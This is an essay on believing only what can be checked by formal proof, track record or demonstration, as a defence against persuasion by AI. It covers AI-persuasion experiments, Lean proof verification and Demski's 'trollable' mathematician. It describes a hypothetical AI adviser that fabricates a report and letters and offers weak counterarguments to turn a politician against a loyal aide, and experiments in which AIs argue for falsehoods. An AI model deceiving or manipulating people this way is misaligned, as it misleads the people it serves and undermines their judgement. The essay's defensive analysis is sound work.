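# Believing only what can be checked: proof, prediction and demonstration as defences against persuasion

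## What it means to believe only what can be checked

A verification gate is a rule that lets a person, a committee or an AI system change a belief only after the relevant claim has passed a specified check. The check may be a formal proof that a computer can follow step by step, a record of forecasts compared with what happened, or a demonstration that other people can repeat. The rule defends against persuaders who can make a false claim sound as good as a true one. Philosophers, essayists and computer scientists have argued for similar rules, though seldom such strict ones.

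*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a politician whose AI adviser says that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician has some trust in the AI because they once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the chief of staff mentions that the human adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report charts the adviser's bad calls on foreign policy, and constituents write in about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report, and some of the letters are synthetic. When the politician asks for counterarguments to the accusation, the AI gives the worst ones available. The politician can find nothing wrong with the AI's argument, even though the accusation is false.

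A politician who followed a verification gate could set the accusation aside without finding its flaw, because it has passed no check. No outside analyst has rerun the numbers behind the report, and the AI's good advice about infrastructure did not test its judgement of people. The politician would trust the old adviser as much as before. The drawback of the rule is that they would do the same if the accusation were true but nobody could verify it.

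### The rule and its variants

Under the strict form of the rule, the mind changes its probability for a claim within the rule's scope only when someone supplies a certificate and a named verifier accepts it. The mind then moves its probability as far as the check warrants. A certificate is material that lets others check the claim, such as a proof or a data file, and the verifier is the person, program or procedure that carries out the check. If a claim fails the check or comes without a certificate, its probability stays the same.

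Each part of the rule can vary. It might apply to everything anyone says, only to what an untrusted source says, or only to subjects in which the listener has been fooled before. Any usable version has to exempt most of what people see and remember for themselves. The rule might accept formal proof alone or several kinds of evidence. A softer version slightly lowers the probability of an uncertified claim instead of leaving it unchanged. Because the rule governs changes of belief, a person who adopts it keeps their existing beliefs without checking them. The rule does not imply that uncheckable claims are meaningless, which is what the philosophical verificationists held.

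The strict rule above restricts what people believe, which is different from restricting what they hear or how they act. It would let the politician read all of the AI's messages without being persuaded by claims they couldn't check. Under a rule about what to hear, the politician could stop reading the messages, or a laboratory could let a new system output only proofs and program code. This would spare the listener from having to judge claims in the moment, but it would shut out true information along with false. A rule about action would let the politician's opinion of the adviser change, but would require a check before anyone lost a job. The strict rule assumes that people can listen to a good argument without being persuaded by it, which is partly a question for experiment.

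### Checks and their errors

A formal proof derives a statement from stated assumptions by stated rules. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, can verify every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This method works only for claims that someone can write in a formal language, which excludes claims such as "this adviser is disloyal".

A track record is a source's past forecasts together with what happened. It is evidence about the source, so moving from a good record to believing a new claim takes a further inference. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a plan that depends on this inference. The plan is to find out which process answers checkable questions best, then give the same process philosophical questions that nobody can check. The politician's AI also had a track record, but it did not cover personnel.

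A repeatable demonstration lets other people test the claim itself by following the same procedure and seeing whether they get the same result. It suits claims about what will happen under conditions that others can recreate, but is much less help in checking what one person privately said to another last month.

Any check can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, where a false claim passes, and a false rejection, where a true claim fails or cannot be checked at all. A check is sound if false claims never pass, or pass with at most a small stated probability. It is complete if true claims within its scope can pass. When the politician checks a claim that an adviser is a saboteur, a false acceptance means losing a loyal adviser, and a false rejection means keeping a saboteur in the office.

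A mind that rejected every claim would never accept a false one, but it would also learn nothing from anyone. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on AI agents that read misleading documents, states, "Persuadability is a feature, not a bug." An agent that gathers information has to accept some of it, and the hard part is identifying what to reject. Writing style is a poor guide. The paper cites findings that human experts detect malicious intent at or below chance, and that generative AI can mimic the style of truthful writing. It concludes that agents, like careful human readers, must look for corroboration and investigate the writer.

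### Why a convincing argument may be no evidence

The central argument for believing only what can be checked comes from *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander came to think this skill would be a disaster for most people. He recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

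He changed his mind after reading other fringe historians, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Most of these arguments therefore had to be wrong, and he could not tell which by reading them. He reasons that if a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep the belief he started with.

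Alexander still trusts his own reason in most matters, and distrusts it mainly when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also grants that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. In ancient history, he sides with the professors of archaeology instead of judging for himself, which is belief based on testimony. His medical example is closer to a verification gate. Doctors ignore exciting new studies, however plausible, until the findings have been through repeated trials and meta-analyses, and institutions exist to do this filtering.

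In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a related view, that a person can find every step of an argument compelling, find no flaw in it, and still know that it is misleading. Clever misleading arguments are common, so an amateur should expect to meet some that look flawless, and meeting one is weak evidence for its conclusion. Fantl accepts that one should therefore sometimes disregard an argument because one knows its conclusion is false, though he calls this unpalatable.

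A review of Fantl's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that an amateur who would easily fall for a bad argument against a belief could just as easily have fallen for a bad argument in its favour. The reviewer thinks that the real protection is knowing what experts believe, and that without this knowledge Fantl's advice permits an "ostrich epistemology" of getting knowledge and then hiding. A verification gate that applies only to new claims has the same defect. Someone who adopts it just after being persuaded of something will keep that conclusion without checking it. The defence is fair only if people also check their old beliefs on contested matters, or return to what they would have thought before hearing the argument.

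### The arithmetic of a check

Alexander's argument is a special case of a general rule for weighing evidence. Write belief as odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's theorem then gives

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

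Suppose a persuader convinces 80% of listeners whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio of "it convinced me" is then 80/80, or 1, so being convinced doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. A check is useful because true claims can pass it far more often than false ones. If 30% of true claims pass and 0.1% of false ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.001, which multiplies the odds by 300. Not passing has a ratio of 0.70/0.999, which multiplies them by about 0.7.

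| Probability before | After a pass | After no pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 97% | 7% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 41% |

The right-hand column shows what the strict rule ignores. Imagine 1,000 claims, half of them true, each starting at 50%. About 150 true claims pass, along with an average of 0.5 false ones. Only 41% of the remaining 850 or so are true, but a mind following the strict rule still holds each of them at 50%, which makes it too credulous about the claims that nobody could certify.

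How much a missing certificate should lower belief in a claim depends on how hard the check is for true claims to pass. If only 1% of true claims could pass, a missing certificate would be almost no evidence against a claim, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99. If 95% could pass, the ratio would be 0.05, and a claim that began at 50% should fall to about 5% when no certificate arrives. The strength of a pass as evidence depends mostly on how rarely false claims pass. If 30% of true claims pass, letting through 1% of false claims instead of 0.1% cuts the likelihood ratio for a pass from 300 to 30.

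A mind could recover the lost information without exposing itself to persuasion, since it can apply the factor of 0.7 without reading the argument. But it must apply the factor only once per claim. Otherwise a persuader could lower its belief in a true claim by repeating the claim ten times without a certificate, because 0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.03. Using 0.7 also means assuming that a persuader who has a certificate would show it.

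### How well AI systems persuade

Alexander took his premise from experience with bad books. Experimenters have since tested versions of it with AI persuaders.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most groups of human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

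| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

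The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words a message at human typing speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (correlation 0.05). These are correlations, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign accuracy at random.

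Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they felt unsure about and discussed it with the AI. In the first experiment, which used a model with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points among those who heard the case in favour and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against. Chance could explain the difference in size between these shifts. Nearly all the theories were false, so the case against was usually the true one, and it produced more of the largest shifts. Of those who heard it, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour.

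A third team tested whether people notice when an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an assistant. The researchers chose which answer the assistant argued for. In one of their four experiments, with 420 students, the assistant was right in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the correct answer the student was most confident in, with confidence averaging 95%. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and to the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Students who got no such feedback gave in to the reliable assistant 38% of the time and to the always-wrong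 one 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant's arguments also mattered, as a one-line hint persuaded 17% of students overall and a conversation persuaded 42%.

Feedback let the students here check the adviser's answers, and without it they could not use the adviser's record at all. Even with feedback, people who judged an adviser correctly did not always act on that judgement. In an earlier experiment on questions that participants were unsure about, they rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Willpower may therefore not be enough to keep people from accepting claims they have not checked.

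The same experiments give a rough likelihood ratio for "it convinced me". Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The AI won 81% of them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood, a ratio of about 1.1, which is enough to move a 50% belief to 53%. With participants who began 50% confident in their own answer, the AI won almost as often with falsehoods as with truths. For those who began at 90%, the fitted success rates were 77% and 60%, a ratio near 1.3. Human persuaders, on the final question of one experiment, won 65% of the time with truths and 33% with falsehoods, a ratio of about 2, though the difference from AI in that experiment was not statistically reliable. Alexander's premise is therefore slightly false in general but nearly true for a listener who knows little about the subject, which is the case he applied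 it to.

His argument requires only that how convincing a claim is be no guide to whether it is true. It doesn't require persuasion to be irresistible, and there is little evidence that it is. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. The always-wrong assistant's 21% switch rate among students was not reliably above chance. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, and an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in conspiracy belief by about two-thirds. The settings were also mild, since participants were volunteers who chatted by text with strangers and had at most a pound at stake.

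Modest defences help too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an AI's intent to persuade reduced the AI's persuasive effect by at least 2 points on each of the 60 policy issues tested. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a small amount of instruction gives some protection. In the experiments in *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second AI that advised the user during the conversation significantly reduced the persuader's success rate, even though it could not block the persuader's messages.

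Future AI systems may be far better at persuasion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. No experiment has yet tested a superhuman persuader. Even the essay with the misled politician predicts only that AI could bring most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted colleague, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

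## Formal proof as a condition for belief

Some claims, most simply the factors of a large number, take enormous work to establish but almost none to check. The encryption method RSA is secure only while nobody can recover two large prime numbers from their product, and its makers published a list of such products for code-breakers to attack. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reports that Eric Lu factored one with 260 digits on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored a larger one using the company's AI model Claude and some idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The researcher's announcement, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), contains little more than the 270-digit challenge number and its two 135-digit factors.

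A laptop can multiply two proposed factors of a challenge number in a fraction of a second. If the product matches the challenge number, the factors are right, whoever or whatever found them. The factors are the certificate, and a false claim can pass the multiplication check only if the arithmetic goes wrong.

Multiplying the claimed factors together can confirm that they are correct, but it can't confirm any other claim made with them. Lu's announcement went viral, and Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asks whether he really did it with "good old pencil and paper". The multiplication can't answer that question, because the result is the same however he found the factors.

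It also matters that people carry out the whole check. Weis's factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as the challenge number does. Anyone can confirm that by hand, but a deceiver who knows that the reader will check only the last three digits could pass with any two numbers that have those endings.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians usually prove claims in prose, which expert readers may misread. Formal proofs are stricter, but they used to be very slow to write. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days.

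Someone who uses Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, first states the theorem in Lean's language. The statement uses definitions, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 proved theorems. The user can then write the proof by hand, call search programs to fill in routine steps, or leave all of it to an AI. Lean turns the result into a formal expression that specifies which rule each step uses and what the step applies the rule to. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks this expression against a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. For example, one rule allows a step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", and the kernel confirms that P is the same in both places.

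A reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel, not the source of the proof. Lean has a public leaderboard for AI-written proofs that accepts any solution that passes an automatic check, however unreadable. Eloquence, reputation and a friendly manner, which help persuade people, have no effect on the kernel.

Trusting a single proof checker is still risky, and AI models found bugs in several of them in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends exporting each proof and running it through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own soundness.

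A rejection is much less informative than a pass. The kernel rejects flawed proofs of true statements as well as all attempted proofs of false ones, so a rejection doesn't show whether the statement is true.

### A theorem whose proof no person has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from well-understood ones at the negative even integers. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and Lean source code. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it.

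The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the file. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one checker took just under 28 minutes.

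On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which the same imaginary reader could finish in three days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it. Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the original version with the help of several AI models, and the 22 November draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore had excellent grounds to believe the theorem before anyone could fully explain why it is true.

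Those grounds are partly testimony, since few people will run the check themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and running out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the company making the claim also supplied the computer that tested it. That would be a weakness if the company were suspected of deception. The Riemann check doesn't have this problem, because Rubinstein and others ran it on their own universities' computers. A verification gate that accepts formal proofs should specify whose runs of the checker count.

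Even after a perfect run, a person still has some things to inspect, including the list of axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, even the theorem they want to prove. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as one, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same hour on a clock face.

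Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but not the premises that the author has written into the theorem. For example, the list for "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" does not include the Riemann hypothesis. The reader must therefore also read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses.

### The formalization gap

The formalization gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what people take it to mean. The Xena post illustrates it with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempted statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

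Something similar nearly happened with the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but in Lean it is convenient for functions to have a value everywhere, so the Mathlib version has an arbitrary one there. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) say they announced their formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone knew what that value was. If it had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. They found it to be about −0.98, after what they call a lengthy and delicate computation. They warn that an AI might exploit this kind of oversight to prove or disprove a much easier statement that only looks like the hypothesis.

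The damage from such a slip depends on whether the formal statement claims too much or too little. If it claims too much, as in the Fermat example, it is false and no proof of it can pass, but a persuader could still prove its negation and announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong. If it claims too little, for instance because nothing can satisfy its conditions, a trivial proof passes and appears to settle a deep question.

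Reading the statement can be a large job. According to the Xena post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for some errors, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a definition so loose that it covers too much would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof does not help detect that error.

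Sometimes the formal code accompanying a paper does not cover the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than this, but saying "the proof is checked in Lean" would mislead anyone who didn't check the code.

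The gap between the formal statement and the intended conjecture is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had examined the statement in Mathlib long before any proof. Whoever wants to persuade others of a result should not also write its formal statement.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A formal proof is a fixed object that the verifier checks from end to end. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier instead asks a powerful prover questions that the prover can't predict, and accepts a small, known chance of error. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls look the same to everyone, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 128 chance of being right seven times in a row. Seven correct answers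 therefore give the verifier good evidence of a difference they can't see.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a test that uses the same idea to check the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's verifier instead picks a random list t of zeros and ones, computes Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct. This takes at most three million multiplications.

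Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover's version has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists, all equally likely:

| Random list t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

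The false product passes half the time, and no false product of any size passes more often. Let D be AB − C, the table of errors. If the product is false, D has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. The check passes only if every entry of Dt is zero. With the rest of t fixed, changing its kth number from 0 to 1 changes the jth entry of Dt by that error, so at most one of the two choices can make the entry zero. A false product therefore passes each check with probability at most 1/2, and seven independent checks with probability at most 1/128, or about 0.8%.

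A true product always passes, so seven passes have a likelihood ratio of at least 128. They raise a 50% belief to over 99% and a 1% belief to at least 56%. This holds only if the prover hands over C before the verifier picks t, because a prover who knew t in advance could build a false C that passes.

Random checks work far less well on an ordinary list than on a matrix. Suppose a conference schedule has 20 items, one of which is a conflict, and the organiser repeatedly checks an item at random. Each check misses the conflict with probability 19/20, so it takes 90 checks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 1%. Reading all 20 items once would find it. Random checks work better on a matrix because one wrong entry affects half of all possible checks, while a scheduling conflict shows up only when someone looks at that item. Most everyday claims resemble the schedule, which limits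 how much a weak verifier can learn from a few clever questions.

### A human verifier who makes mistakes

Classical interactive proofs assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption. Their verifier is a person with limited time who questions a large language model (LLM) and sometimes gets a check wrong.

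Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with a score of 1, and each pass divides the score by q̄. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. They reject it at the first failure, or if time runs out before the score reaches 1/δ.

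Under the soundness theorem, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the LLM adapts its answers. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise sets it to zero, so the average score never exceeds 1. Since the score also can't go below zero, it can reach 100 in at most 1% of reviews of false claims. The completeness theorem covers true claims from an honest LLM. If the LLM answers each question adequately with probability at least a, and an error-free review needs K checks, the person accepts with probability at least (ac)ᴷ.

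Longer reviews let fewer false claims through but give true claims more chances to fail. The table applies the two theorems to Freivalds's test, with δ set to 1% and an LLM that always answers adequately.

| Chance of doing each check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 100% |
| 99% | 7 | 93% |
| 95% | 8 | 66% |
| 90% | 8 | 43% |

A person who makes a mistake on one check in ten can still keep out false claims, but may reject more than half of the true ones. In an example with 20 × 20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues aim for at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. Five checks meet both targets, but four accept too many false claims and six reject too many true ones. They assume that a person multiplying the matrices directly would get such a long calculation right only 94% of the time, which misses the target for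 false acceptances. If they assume half the mental load for direct multiplication, it meets both targets. The advantage of small checks therefore depends on facts about people that nobody has measured.

The paper's own scheduling example is discouraging. A person who gets 90% of checks right has to check a schedule against 100 requirements, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. This takes 332 passes. If the person has time for only 20, they reject every schedule, including the good ones.

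A persuader could also attack c. The theorems apply only if c holds against every possible LLM, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes the person's check harder. An average success rate measured with cooperative LLMs would not establish that.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second LLM played the verifier. They used two question sets: GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder and covers many fields. The table shows the share of true and of false first answers that the verifier accepted without the prover changing them, and the resulting likelihood ratio.

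| Questions | Prover / verifier | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

In the third row, acceptance was, if anything, a sign that the answer was wrong. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier accepted 6% of these defences. When they also told the prover that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 9%, but the difference could be due to chance.

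These simulations don't test the theorems. The verifier LLM chose its own questions, ran no check with a known error rate and kept no score, and no people took part. The simulations are better evidence about what happens without such checks, when a weaker model argues with a stronger one and decides whether it is satisfied. On the hardest questions, this gave little or no protection.

### What proof cannot reach

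Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true statements cannot be proved within any given consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. A mind that changed its beliefs only on formal proof would never change the probability it first gave such statements, however powerful its prover. Zhang and colleagues exclude these cases by restricting their theorems to statements that some procedure could settle.

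Adding axioms makes more statements provable, but persuaders can exploit the choice of axioms. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. A persuader could validly prove it by adding one axiom or refute it by adding another. Anyone who believes only what is formally proved must therefore fix the axioms before hearing any arguments.

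In practice, a truth is more likely to fail this condition because nobody has found a proof yet. Anyone who waited for proof would have kept the Riemann hypothesis at its original odds until November 2026, even though computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line. In factoring, Weis's two numbers prove that someone can break a 270-digit key, but nobody has proved that longer keys are safe. Ivezic judges, without proof, that the same system's 2,048-bit keys remain out of reach for ordinary computers.

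Proofs of claims about the world have a further limit, because they justify belief in a conclusion only if there is reason to believe the premises. An engineer might prove that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes, given the strength of its steel, the quality of its welds and a model of how loads spread. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, but somebody still has to test the steel. Uncertainty in the premises also adds up. If a proof uses ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, it guarantees only that its conclusion is at least about 60% likely.

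Words such as "safe" and "disloyal" also widen the formalization gap, because people disagree about how to define them formally. Even with an agreed definition, a proof would do little to protect the politician whose AI accused a longtime adviser. The AI had made up the think-tank report, but it could have validly derived the adviser's disloyalty from the premise that the report was accurate, and the kernel would have accepted the derivation.

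## How selected truths can mislead a mind that accepts only verified claims

The politician's AI could also have made its case against the adviser using only true claims. Anyone who advises politicians for twenty years will give some bad advice, miss some important meetings and have lunch with some rivals. The AI could pick the three worst incidents from the record and submit genuine documents for each, all of which would pass a check. A politician who drew conclusions from them would be relying on evidence the AI had selected. Selective disclosure like this works even in mathematics, where checks are close to perfect.

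### Moving a belief with theorems alone

*All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an essay the researcher Abram Demski posted no later than May 2016, describes an idealised mathematician who gives every sentence of arithmetic a probability and updates those probabilities by Bayes's theorem whenever someone proves something. Demski calls this mathematician "trollable" because a persuader who shows them only genuine theorems can push the probability of an unsettled sentence as close to 0 or 1 as the persuader likes. His main proof covers a mathematician who updates on the fact that a sentence is provable. A shorter proof, mostly by Scott Garrabrant, covers one who updates on the theorem itself.

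The shorter proof assumes that a computer program can calculate the mathematician's probabilities, that these probabilities follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has probability zero. It doesn't require the mathematician to recognise every theorem, because no program could do that.

The mathematician is unsure about some sentence φ. The first step is to show that some theorem T has a probability of at most 1/2 given φ, written P(T | φ) ≤ 1/2. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then calculate any sentence's probability given φ and answer "provable" if the result was above 1/2 and "refutable" if not. It would be right about every sentence that can be proved or refuted.

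No program can do this. If one could, a logician could use Gödel's methods to build a sentence G that means "the program answers 'refutable' when given G". If the program does answer "refutable", G is true and can be proved by writing out the program's run step by step, so the program should have answered "provable". If it answers "provable", writing out the run refutes G, so the program is wrong again. There must therefore be a theorem T with P(T | φ) ≤ 1/2.

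The persuader now shows the mathematician the sentence "φ implies T". This is a theorem, because T is true whether or not φ is. It rules out only the case in which φ is true and T is false. That case held at least half of φ's probability, while the negation of φ loses nothing. In symbols,

new odds of φ = P(φ and T) / P(not φ) ≤ ½ × P(φ) / P(not φ).

After the update, the mathematician's probabilities still meet the proof's assumptions, so the persuader can find another theorem and repeat the process. The table shows a mathematician who starts out 80% sure of φ and whose odds on φ exactly halve with each update.

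| Theorems shown | Odds of φ | Probability of φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

To raise the probability of φ again, the persuader applies the same trick to its negation. A suitable theorem of the form "not φ implies T" at least doubles the odds of φ, so five of them bring its probability back to 80% or more. The persuader can keep moving the probability up and down forever if φ can never be proved or refuted. A proof of φ would end this, but until someone finds one, the mathematician may be almost certain that φ is false.

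Demski's real-life example is the axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite collections. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds the paradox hard to believe may reasonably doubt the axiom after learning this. In the persuader's version, the surprising consequence is a theorem, so the fact that φ implies it is no reason to doubt φ.

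The trick depends on withholding the fact that T is true. Suppose a mathematician thinks φ is 80% likely, and T is 50% likely whether or not φ is true. Learning "φ implies T" cuts φ's share of the probability from 80 to 40 and leaves its negation's share at 20, so φ falls to 67%. If the mathematician then learned T, the 20 would fall to 10, and φ would return to 80%. The easiest proof of "φ implies T" proves T and never mentions φ, so anyone who read it would learn both facts, but a mind told only that the proof checker accepted "φ implies T" would not learn T. A verification gate should therefore take in everything that a certificate establishes. This is only a partial defence, because the persuader can also look for theorems that the mathematician thinks are less likely if φ is true than if it is false, and learning one of those lowers the probability of φ directly.

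The attack also has practical limits. The persuader has to know the mathematician's probabilities, and although the proof shows that T exists, there may be no quick way to find it. Demski worries less about outside persuaders than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

### Updating on what someone chose to show

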